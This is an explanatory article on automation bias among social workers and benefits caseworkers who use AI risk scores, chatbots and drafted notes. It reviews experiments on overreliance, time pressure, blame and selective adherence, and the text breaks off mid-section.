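# Automation bias among social workers and other public-service professionals who use AI recommendations

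## What automation bias means in casework

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of doing one's own checking and reasoning, so that the person repeats the system's errors. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare. It now matters in social services because caseworkers often work with a computed score, a suggested answer or a machine-written draft. Here, "caseworker" means anyone who assesses, advises or decides about individual clients of a social or public service, with or without a social work qualification. Some experiments have found strong deference to wrong advice, while several studies of child-protection offices have found workers overriding or ignoring the tool.

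A worker on a child-abuse hotline might take a call from a neighbour who says a four-year-old is alone most evenings. The worker has a few minutes to screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. The worker's computer also shows a risk score, a number that a statistical model computes from past records to predict an outcome such as the child's removal from home. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using such a model in 2016. StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government, reports in *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the county's scores run from 1 to 20 and that a low score means low predicted risk.

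Suppose the score is 3, but the file shows that the family moved to the county last spring, so there are few local records to base a score on. A worker who sees the 3 and closes the report without opening the file has shown automation bias. The agency's database would hold the same entry if the worker had first opened the file and thought about what the neighbour described, but that would not be automation bias, even if the decision later proved wrong.

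### The terms

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the usual formal definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, a benefits adviser tells a 70-year-old client that a medical expense does not count because a chatbot gave the rule for younger adults, even though the adviser can see the client's age. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a social worker files an AI-drafted visit note without noticing that it leaves out the bruise the child mentioned.

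Omission errors are easy to overlook in a discussion of "bad advice" because they occur when the software gives no advice, but they can be just as common as commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than a control group did without software. Omission errors somewhat outnumbered commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one test condition.

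Complacency, a related idea, means watching a system less closely because it has usually been right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch an error when they work with a generally reliable system, have several tasks on hand and are near the end of a shift. A team manager who has approved forty accurate drafts and skims the forty-first is complacent. Automation bias refers instead to what a person does with a particular output. In practice the two overlap, and *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisational responsibility for algorithmic advice, treats them as similar failures to question a suggestion or look further.

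Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both words describe behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or avoid risk. A caseworker who dislikes the risk tool but follows a wrong score because a supervisor expects it has still overrelied. Not every case of overreliance is automation bias. A new adviser who looks up the rule, misreads it and therefore accepts a wrong answer has overrelied despite genuinely trying to check it.

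A hotline worker would be underrelying on the tool if they dismissed a score of 19 because the caller sounded unsure, when the score correctly reflected a string of earlier reports. The tendency to do this is often called algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of erroneous risk scores, identifies the type of task and the level of automation as two signs of whether algorithm aversion or automation bias is likely to prevail. There is therefore no reason to expect the same tendency to prevail with every tool and in every office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

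Selective adherence is following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, including stereotypes. For example, a benefits investigator might act on a high fraud score for a migrant family but ask for a second look when a family much like the investigator's own gets the same score. An average acceptance rate would hide this pattern, because the investigator might accept half of all high scores, which looks like healthy scepticism, while the errors affect one group of clients.

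### What appears on the screen, and what it takes to check it

Workers now receive three main kinds of output, and they differ a good deal in how a person could find a mistake.

Risk scores and categories are the oldest of these recommendations. A worker can check whether the underlying records belong to the right family, whether they are current, and whether the model lacked relevant information. The worker cannot check the score itself like a sum, because it is a probability, and a child with a low score may still come to harm without the model having malfunctioned. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the US Administration for Children and Families, describes automated models as relying on information already in case management systems. The score may therefore leave out what a neighbour said two minutes ago. Weighing the neighbour's account against the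 score takes skill as well as time.

Chatbots answer questions about rules. These questions usually have a right answer that somebody can look up, but it depends on the details of the client. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested caseworkers on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-assistance scheme. One question asked whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which a senior can do but an adult under 60 without a legal disability cannot. An adviser can easily pass on a fluent answer that is correct for a different client. To check the chatbot's reply, the adviser has to find the rule and compare its conditions with the client's age and disability status.

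Such checks are still necessary. As of 12 October 2026, the best model scored 76.93% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models help people navigate SNAP.

Drafted records are the newest kind. An AI transcription tool records a meeting and drafts notes, summaries or assessments from it. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Imogen Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes interviews with social workers who had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts in such drafts. Parker reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours. Someone who was at the meeting may notice an invented sentence. Parker points out that a slight, persistent gender bias in the wording is harder to see. A missing sentence is harder still to notice, because the reader has to remember what was said or go back to the recording.

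The same difficulty is greater with summaries of long case files. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace broad themes in a case but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. To find out what a summary has left out, a worker must read the notes that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

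### How widely services use these tools

For *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers in the United States between October 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 63.5% had used AI in their current role, as had 60.6% of those in child welfare and family services. Writing was the most common use: 32.5% used AI for correspondence and reports and 29.1% for clinical documentation, while 4.2% used it to predict risk. The sample leans towards therapists (more than half worked in mental health), so it is a rough guide to public agencies. The results do suggest that individuals have adopted AI faster than their employers, since fewer than 60 respondents reported that AI was part of most processes in their organisation.

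Risk models remain uncommon in American child welfare. According to StateScoop, 21 state and local agencies were represented at a federal roundtable in December 2025, and only four of the states, California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania, had counties that used such models. Most agencies still rely on manual risk assessment tools, according to the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF). That may change. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACF has committed $6 million to states that want to expand pilots of predictive models.

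Benefits offices are also at an early stage, though their plans are large. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., with a focus on benefits delivery. It placed 26 of the 51 in its lowest category for putting AI into operation and none in its highest. According to Yoo and colleagues, Maryland has contracted for an assistant to help caseworkers verify documents and validate eligibility in a programme where staff process more than 150,000 documents by hand each month.

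The clearest UK figures on AI use are for transcription. Parker reports that a single tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of English authorities piloting tools that write up assessment meetings in standard templates. A broader survey, for the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), found that 95% of responding English councils were using or exploring AI, but only a third of councils replied, and half of those were just beginning. Social Work Today reports that some employers of social workers do not use AI because of cost, poor infrastructure or doubt about how to deploy it.

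Caseworkers who use AI today are therefore much more likely to see a draft than a risk score. Research on overreliance developed around outputs like risk scores, where the advice is a single answer that a person accepts or rejects.

### The basic measure

The simplest way to measure the harm from wrong advice is a subtraction:

**effect of wrong advice = accuracy when shown wrong advice − accuracy with no advice**

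A negative result means the advice led people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. In a made-up example, caseworkers answer 75% of easy questions correctly on their own and 25% when a wrong suggestion appears beside the question, so the effect is −50 percentage points, a fall of two-thirds. Gosciak and colleagues also found a fall of two-thirds on easy questions in their randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Experts had verified every answer in advance, and a control group worked without suggestions.

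Both features are necessary. Without a verified answer, nobody can tell whether the advice was right, so accepting it could be good judgement or bad. The control group shows how caseworkers do without the advice. On the hardest questions its members scored 22%, about what random guessing would produce. A caseworker who follows a wrong suggestion on one of those questions would most likely have been wrong anyway, so the suggestion has probably done little harm. Wrong advice does more harm on easy questions, where it replaces an answer the caseworker would have known.

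The experiment also found underreliance. When every chatbot suggestion was correct, caseworkers scored only 65% on the hard questions, although they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion.

Many studies use a different design, in which participants answer first, see the advice and may then change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this design in 20 of them. It lets researchers see whether the advice changed a participant's answer. If a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, simply counting agreement with wrong advice would record overreliance even though the advice changed nothing. However, 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, which makes them less informative about caseworkers.

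Decisions in social work often have no known right answer and no comparison group. If a hotline worker screens out a report, no investigator visits and nobody learns what a visit would have found. Later events are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Jason Baron, an economist who studies these models, told StateScoop that a high score means a very high likelihood of the child's removal two years later. But officials decide whether to remove a child. The same article cites a United Nations report that found over 75% of US removals follow allegations of neglect, which in many cases stem from poverty. A model can therefore predict removal correctly even if nobody has shown that the child was in danger.

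Comparison groups are scarce for practical reasons. If an agency introduces a tool in every office at once, no workers are handling similar cases without it in the same months. Workers who see the score from the start also leave no record of a first judgement. Agencies usually do have a count of overrides (decisions that depart from the system's recommendation), but the count alone cannot show whether the worker or the system was right.

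The subtraction hardly applies to drafted records. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures require a single known answer, but a person may accept one claim in a draft and reject another. They suggest measuring how much people edit, and running controlled studies with planted errors. Planted errors seem the better test for case notes, since a worker may leave a draft unedited because it is accurate or because they haven't read it.

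### Three links in one claim

The worry about AI in overloaded services combines three claims that are usually presented as one. The first is that workers who are short of time defer to the system. The second is that workers who defer fail to catch the system's errors. The third is that deferring over a long period reduces professional skill and the quality of care. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

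To test whether time pressure makes workers more likely to accept AI advice, researchers need to compare how people treat the same advice when they are hurried and when they are not. High acceptance in a busy office is weak evidence, because the advice might be good. Pressure could also make workers less likely to follow the advice, if they are too busy to open the tool and read it.

Testing the second link requires the basic measure, which compares people given wrong advice with people working unaided on cases where the right answer is known. Even a clear result doesn't show whether a service is better or worse off overall. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, chatbots that were right only 53% to 73% of the time still raised caseworkers' average accuracy by 8 percentage points. Some errors got through, but the correct suggestions helped more than the wrong ones hurt. Both the average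 and the harm from wrong suggestions matter, because a family can still lose food assistance through one of those errors.

The third link concerns deskilling, which is the loss of a professional ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work that would exercise it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish a single failure of judgement from a settled habit of letting a system do one's thinking, and note that either can occur without the other. A worker who depends on a tool that is almost always right could lose the ability to write an assessment with few instances of overreliance. A single afternoon's experiment cannot detect this loss. Researchers would need to test the same workers repeatedly without the tool, over months or years, and gather separate evidence on what happened to their clients.

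## Theory: why heavy caseloads could lead to deference

A benefits adviser with thirty cases waiting asks a chatbot about a medical deduction and gets an answer that looks right. Checking it might take a quarter of an hour. A simple model sets out what the choice depends on. The adviser checks when

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would find the error. L is the loss from an uncaught error, so far as the worker takes it into account, and c is the time the check takes, both measured in minutes. L might include the work of reopening the case, plus some weight for what the client goes through in the meantime. The figures below are illustrative.

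| Situation | p | d | L (minutes) | p × d × L | c (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 70% | 600 | 21 | 15 | Check |
| The advice is wrong less often | 2% | 70% | 600 | 8.4 | 15 | Skip |
| The worker counts only part of the loss | 5% | 70% | 200 | 7 | 15 | Skip |
| A hurried check finds fewer errors | 5% | 40% | 600 | 12 | 15 | Skip |
| A long queue doubles the cost of each minute | 5% | 70% | 600 | 21 | 30 | Skip |

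Most obviously, workers with heavy caseloads check the tool's recommendations more hurriedly, and each minute they spend checking is needed more urgently for other cases. A heavy caseload may also affect how often workers think the tool is wrong and how much of the harm from its mistakes they take into account.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

If 2% of 1,000 chatbot answers are wrong, checking them all would take 250 hours and catch 14 of the 20 errors. Catching an error saves 10 hours, so the checks would save 140 hours. An adviser who skips them will pass on some wrong answers that harm clients, but the service could do more good with the 250 hours. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the same amount of checking would catch 35 errors and save 350 hours.

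Relying on the AI is reasonable when the true figures favour skipping the check. It is automation bias if the adviser skips the check only because a long run of good answers has led them to assume a 2% error rate when the real rate is 5%. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

The chance of error also varies from case to case. A risk score based on few local records is more likely to be wrong than the tool's average score. A hotline worker who notices this and opens the file is using the tool well, even if the same worker accepts most scores without opening the file.

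A worker who counts only 200 of the 600 minutes lost has judged the tool correctly. The other 400 minutes fall on the client, or on a colleague who handles the appeal. The worker has still relied on the output in place of a check that was in the client's interest, but teaching this worker about error rates would not help much.

Harm to a child is hard to measure in minutes, but almost any reasonable value of L would make a check worthwhile. However, time spent checking one report leaves less for the other children on the list. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of child-protection team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, and found that teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report. An extra 15-minute check on every report would more than double that time.

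### Attention divided among several tasks

Often the worker never decides whether to check, though the model treats checking as a decision. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely through attention. When a person has several tasks at once, attention moves to the manual ones, because they stop if the person stops, while the automated task carries on by itself. Since the system is usually right, nothing bad follows, so the person goes on watching it less and is attending to something else when it makes a mistake.

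Parasuraman and Manzey found that people became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. That would be a problem for an agency that counts on its most experienced staff to catch errors. A hotline worker who is listening to a distressed caller, typing notes and searching for an address has little attention left to judge whether a score of 3 makes sense.

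Much of this research concerns people who monitor instruments continuously, whereas a caseworker may look at a score once and move on. Researchers have also found automation bias in some single-task experiments, perhaps because verifying the output was demanding enough on its own. The attention explanation fits best when a worker has to compare a draft or score with a lot of other material while doing something else. It also covers a worker who opens the right page but doesn't take in what it says, which amounts to a lower value of d.

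Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose almost the reverse. In their theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when work demands too little of it, so performance suffers from underload. Both ideas can be true of the same office. For example, a social worker with sixty AI-drafted notes to approve by Friday has too many cases and very little to do in each. If both are true, deference need not rise steadily with workload, and a study that compares only two levels of workload could easily miss the pattern.

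### The machine as an authority or a shortcut

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes two further reasons psychologists have given for following a machine: belief in its superiority and "cognitive laziness". People who treat the machine as an authority may see contrary evidence and still trust the machine more, while those who use it as a shortcut don't look at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) similarly distinguishes a strong bias, in which people set aside evidence they know about, from a weak one, in which they do not consult it. Putting the evidence next to the advice should help with the weak bias but do little about the strong one.

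*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the full design. Eighty students worked on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

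The eight sessions contained 100 events in total. The aid gave no instruction at six events and a wrong instruction at another six. The experimenters had told participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no control figure because students without the aid had no instructions from it to follow.

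In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid made more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), because the aid was usually right. The abstract describes the unaided group as outperforming the aided one, which is true for the events the aid missed. The experiment is strong evidence that an aid can cause people to miss things, but it provides only weak evidence that they would do better without one.

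The aided students underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average they estimated that it notified them of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. In the model's terms, they overestimated p and still often failed to check, which is some evidence against the idea that people defer because they think the machine is superior. However, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

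Skitka then tried to separate the two explanations with three paper scenarios and 200 students. In one, students imagined hearing a bang in an aircraft and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which gave reliability figures for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a group with no preference would average zero. The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for a similar story about a car and 0.04 for one about a nuclear power plant.

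When both sources were visible, the students as a group did not favour the computer. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from acting before checking other information, which supports the shortcut explanation. That inference is reasonable, but the scenarios made the comparison unusually easy by giving a reliability percentage for each source. A caseworker doesn't get such percentages for a neighbour's account and a risk score. Later experiments with automated aids also suggest that some people find contrary information and then discount it.

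### Coping with too many clients

A caseworker might know exactly how often the tool is wrong and still let its errors through. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) explains how that could happen. The book is about "street-level bureaucrats", such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal with the public and have wide discretion. They are trained to respond to each person as an individual. With too many clients and too few resources to do this, they develop routines for handling people in bulk. Lipsky argues that these routines effectively become public policy, because clients meet the government through these workers.

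One of the routines is "rubber-stamping", which means accepting someone else's judgement instead of making an independent assessment. Lipsky had human judgements in mind, but the idea extends naturally to a risk score or a chatbot's answer. These are tempting to accept because they arrive immediately and the worker doesn't have to ring anybody to get them.

A tool that saves time may not give workers more time to check its output. Lipsky argues that agencies always have more cases to hand out, so a worker who appears to have time to spare soon gets another assignment. If a transcription tool saves twenty minutes per visit and the manager responds by adding visits, the worker has no more time for checking than before.

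Lipsky also describes workers adjusting their expectations until they believe that clients are getting the best that circumstances allow. A worker who at first skips checks reluctantly may come to consider unchecked output good enough. The deference would then continue even after caseloads fell, particularly if the worker's ability to check had also weakened from lack of practice.

Lipsky's book is a general theory of public service work, and he warns that its generalisations will not fit every occupation equally well. It does not show that busy caseworkers accept computer output without checking it. Under the same pressure, they might refer the case elsewhere, let the queue grow or use their own rules of thumb.

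### Who takes the blame

Suppose a worker has checked the file and is 70% sure that a low score is wrong. If the worker follows the score and a child comes to harm, the record shows that the decision matched the agency's own tool. If the worker overrides the score and is mistaken, the record shows that the worker saw the correct score and rejected it.

Suppose a worker is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong, and would get 1 unit of blame for a mistake after complying but 3 for a mistake after overriding. The expected blame is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for complying and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for overriding, so complying is safer for the worker. Overriding would become safer only if the worker were more than 75% sure, compared with 50% if the blame were equal. The numbers are invented, but any such gap in blame makes workers follow some advice that they think is probably wrong. An agency widens the gap if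 it also requires a supervisor's approval for each override.

This worker has overrelied on the AI without automation bias, but over time the two are likely to occur together, because a worker who would not dare to act on an error has little reason to spend 15 minutes looking for one.

Fear of blame can also make workers distrust a score. After a child's death has been in the newspapers, an office may blame anyone who screened out a report, whatever the score was. Workers would then follow high scores and distrust low ones. Participants in Skitka's nuclear-plant scenario showed a similar bias. They tended to side with whichever source, the computer or the gauges, indicated a shutdown, and the tendency was stronger when doing nothing could release radiation. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues recorded caseworkers worrying that a supervisor might overturn their decision to screen out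 a report "because of the score".

People may also feel less responsible when a machine has given the answer, apart from any punishment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this a "moral buffer" between the official and the decision. In the flight experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been describing or excusing what they had just done.

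Making people accountable should raise L and so lead them to check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this on professional pilots in flight simulations. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Why professionals might resist instead

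In theory, workers could instead resist AI recommendations. Experienced workers have their own methods, know things about a family that aren't in any database, and may see a score as a threat to their standing. According to research on algorithm aversion, people can also be less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a colleague's, so a worker who remembers one absurd score may ignore later ones.

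Eiermann and colleagues describe four ways officials might respond to risk scores. They may defer, especially if the scores seem more accurate than their own judgement or lighten their workload. They may accept the idea of scoring but use local knowledge to correct for what the model leaves out. If the rules require a tool they find useless, they may open it, record the number and carry on as before. Or they may resist the tool outright to protect their autonomy and expertise. In all four cases, an agency's log could show that staff had opened every score.

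Lipsky's book also gives a reason to expect resistance. Workers under pressure form private ideas of what their job is, such as keeping families together or closing cases quickly, and hold on to them firmly because they make the work bearable. The same overloaded workers who rubber-stamp other things would resist a tool built around a different aim.

A heavy caseload could increase or reduce deference, and the direction may depend on when the worker sees the system's answer. If the answer comes first, or the form is already filled in, accepting it is quickest, but a worker who has already reached a judgement saves time by keeping it. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after their initial discussion, which should make deference less likely there than in an office where the score appears at the top of the page.

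Selective adherence would produce a mixture of the two. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that officials give more weight to information that fits their existing beliefs, and that an apparently neutral algorithm could make them feel free to act on a stereotype. Lipsky lists stereotyping among the ways overworked staff get through their cases, so a heavy caseload could strengthen selective adherence.

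### Predictions that studies could check

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | People miss more errors when another task competes, even if they are experienced | Add a second task and record whether people look at the evidence |
| Machine as authority | People follow wrong advice with the contrary evidence in view, and follow a computer more than a colleague | Give identical advice under both labels |
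| Shortcut | Errors fall when the evidence is easier to reach | Vary the number of steps needed to find it |
| Coping with caseload | Unchecked acceptance rises with the queue, even among people who know the error rate | State the error rate and vary the number of clients waiting |
| Blame | Official decisions follow the advice more closely than private judgements do | Collect both, and vary who answers for a mistake |
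| Professional distrust | People reject right advice as well as wrong advice | Mix the two and compare with unaided work |
| Selective adherence | The same advice gets a different reception for different clients | Change only the client's name or background |

Several of these mechanisms could operate together. Records of what workers opened and read would help to distinguish them by showing whether a worker who followed a recommendation had seen the evidence against it.

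A study testing whether heavy workloads increase deference needs an unaided group at each level of workload, because hurried people make more mistakes with or without a computer. In a hypothetical example, unaided accuracy is 75% under a light load and 60% under a heavy one, and wrong advice lowers accuracy to 50% under the light load. If accuracy with wrong advice is 35% under the heavy load, the advice has lowered it by 25 percentage points in both conditions, so the workload has made everyone less accurate without increasing deference. If it is 20%, the reduction has grown from 25 points to 40, which suggests that the workload has increased deference.

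The kind of pressure also matters. A two-minute limit can make checking impossible, so accepting the advice then shows little about a person's attitude to it. With a queue, people can still check if they are willing to make somebody wait. The queue is closer to Lipsky's account and to most casework.

The experiment on electronic prescribing tested part of the overload explanation. Medical students completed simple and complex prescribing tasks, and the complex ones increased their mental load. However, the students who missed prescribing errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them. This counts against the simple idea that people defer because they are overloaded, and fits better with people putting too little effort into checking. The low load could also be a result of not checking, since someone who takes the lack of an alert to mean that a prescription is safe has less to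 think about. The experiment also varied the difficulty of the task rather than the number of patients waiting, so it did not directly test the effect of a heavy caseload.

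## Controlled experiments with officials and caseworkers

If people defer to a computer because they see it as an authority, they should follow its advice more readily than the same advice from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. They recruited 605 citizens in February 2020, another 904 in March 2020 and 1,345 civil servants in February 2021.

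### The same score from an algorithm or an expert

Participants played members of a secondary school's board, a role that ordinary citizens can hold in the Netherlands. Three teachers were finishing a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

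The researchers made the scores conflict with the written evaluations. The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the teacher who scored 4 never had the worst written evaluation, and for many participants she had the best. Anyone who chose to let her go had followed the score against the written evidence. The scenario was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

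| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. They answered shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them wary. In line with that explanation, the difference was not significant among the 498 civil servants who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms (6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts).

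Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias. They tested for it as greater deference to a machine than to a person, and their results are good evidence against that in this task. The experiments are a much weaker test of whether people use a machine's answer to save effort, because the written evaluation was a brief summary in the same table as the score, so participants didn't have to look for it.

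The experiments also had no right answer and no group that saw the evaluations without scores. If the scores really were 95% accurate, the large majority who dropped the teacher with the worst evaluation may have been ignoring good advice.

### Advice that fits a stereotype or a hunch

In the two later experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence by varying the surname of the teacher with the score of 4. She had either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes.

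Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% (47 of 383) followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% (35 of 409) followed it against the Dutch one. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). It also loses significance when the researchers exclude participants who had misread the task.

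Most of the gap came from participants who believed that human experts had produced the scores. In that group, 12.9% followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% followed it against the Dutch teacher. Among participants given the algorithm's scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to strengthen selective adherence but found no sign that it did.

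Only 5.0% of the civil servants followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, compared with 8.3% against the Dutch one, which is the opposite of what the stereotype would predict. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but that this effect may not last. They also say the civil servants may have given the answers that looked best, especially as the survey panel had links to the government. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that officials are free of a bias that citizens have.

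In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied professional intuition instead of stereotypes. They gave 124 Dutch police officers three invented scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) in which the officers had to help close off the area around the crime. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes, and the officers chose between two locations. The system's recommendation either matched or contradicted an officer's intuitive judgement, and it came with or without a short explanation.

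In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Selten and colleagues find this partly reassuring, since officers who keep to their own view can correct a faulty recommendation. But these officers would also reject good recommendations that could correct their own bias.

Officers who follow advice only when they already agree with it go where they would have gone anyway. If they would pick the right location 70% of the time on their own, they would still be right 70% of the time with a system that is 90% accurate. They could still accept most of the recommendations, which would look like heavy reliance in a log of their decisions.

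### Chatbot suggestions on food-assistance rules

A caseworker who isn't sure whether a cash gift counts as income may have no judgement of their own to weigh against a confident AI answer, whereas police officers choosing a street have a hunch. Gosciak and colleagues studied 125 caseworkers in this position. They help clients with a dozen or more benefit programmes, so they rarely become experts in any one of them. On average, they had about four years' experience.

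Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the SNAP food-assistance rules as California applies them. The questions were difficult because the researchers based them on errors that government reviewers had found in real SNAP cases. Each question had four or five possible answers, so guessing would give a score of 20% to 25%. A panel beside the question showed details of the client, such as age and disability status.

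Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The suggestions were real answers collected beforehand from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Experts helped pick the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. The researchers could then set how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21 out of 45 (53% accuracy), so the results do not depend on how good the two models were.

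| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain over unaided (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% | – |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 |

Suggestions helped on average at every level of quality, but they saved almost no time. The typical caseworker spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one.

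The averages do not show the effect of wrong suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues measured it using only the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion to show. Caseworkers got 38% of these right with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one, and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, a loss of about half the correct answers that caseworkers would have given unaided.

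The answers to four questions depended on the client's details, such as whether the client was self-employed. Caseworkers got 33% of these questions right without a suggestion, but only 7% when they were shown a wrong one. The relevant details were on the screen, so these mistakes nearly fit the definition of a commission error, although a caseworker would still have needed to know the rule to see why those details mattered.

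Inattention does not seem to explain the harm from wrong suggestions. More than a third of the caseworkers failed a deliberately difficult attention check halfway through the test. Among those who passed, a wrong suggestion still lowered accuracy on easy questions from 79% to 24%, a slightly larger fall than in the whole group.

### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

After the test, the caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been correct. Their estimates were almost unrelated to the chatbot's real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Caseworkers who had seen 21 wrong suggestions were about as likely to think well of the chatbot as those who had seen none.

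Caseworkers agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones. How often they agreed varied mainly from one caseworker to another, and those who accepted many suggestions early in the test kept accepting them.

A rough calculation gives a similar picture. Suppose that caseworkers adopt the suggestion on a fixed share of questions, **f**, and answer the rest as they would have done unaided. On the 35 questions, their accuracy would then be:

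- with wrong suggestions: (1 − f) × 38%
- with correct suggestions: f + (1 − f) × 38%

The actual result was 18.5% with wrong suggestions, which makes f about 51%, and 72.9% with correct suggestions, which makes f about 56%. On this estimate, caseworkers adopted correct suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones. The model is crude, and the two shares differ more when it is applied to easy and hard questions separately.

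The caseworkers who thought most highly of the chatbot also scored best. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy levels they had set for the chatbot rather than to the caseworkers' good judgement. Even the least accurate chatbot was right 53% of the time, slightly more often than the unaided caseworkers, so anyone who trusted it and copied its answers would tend to do better.

### How accurate a chatbot has to be

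A chatbot raises accuracy overall if its correct suggestions add more right answers than its wrong ones take away. The break-even point is the chatbot accuracy at which the two effects cancel out:

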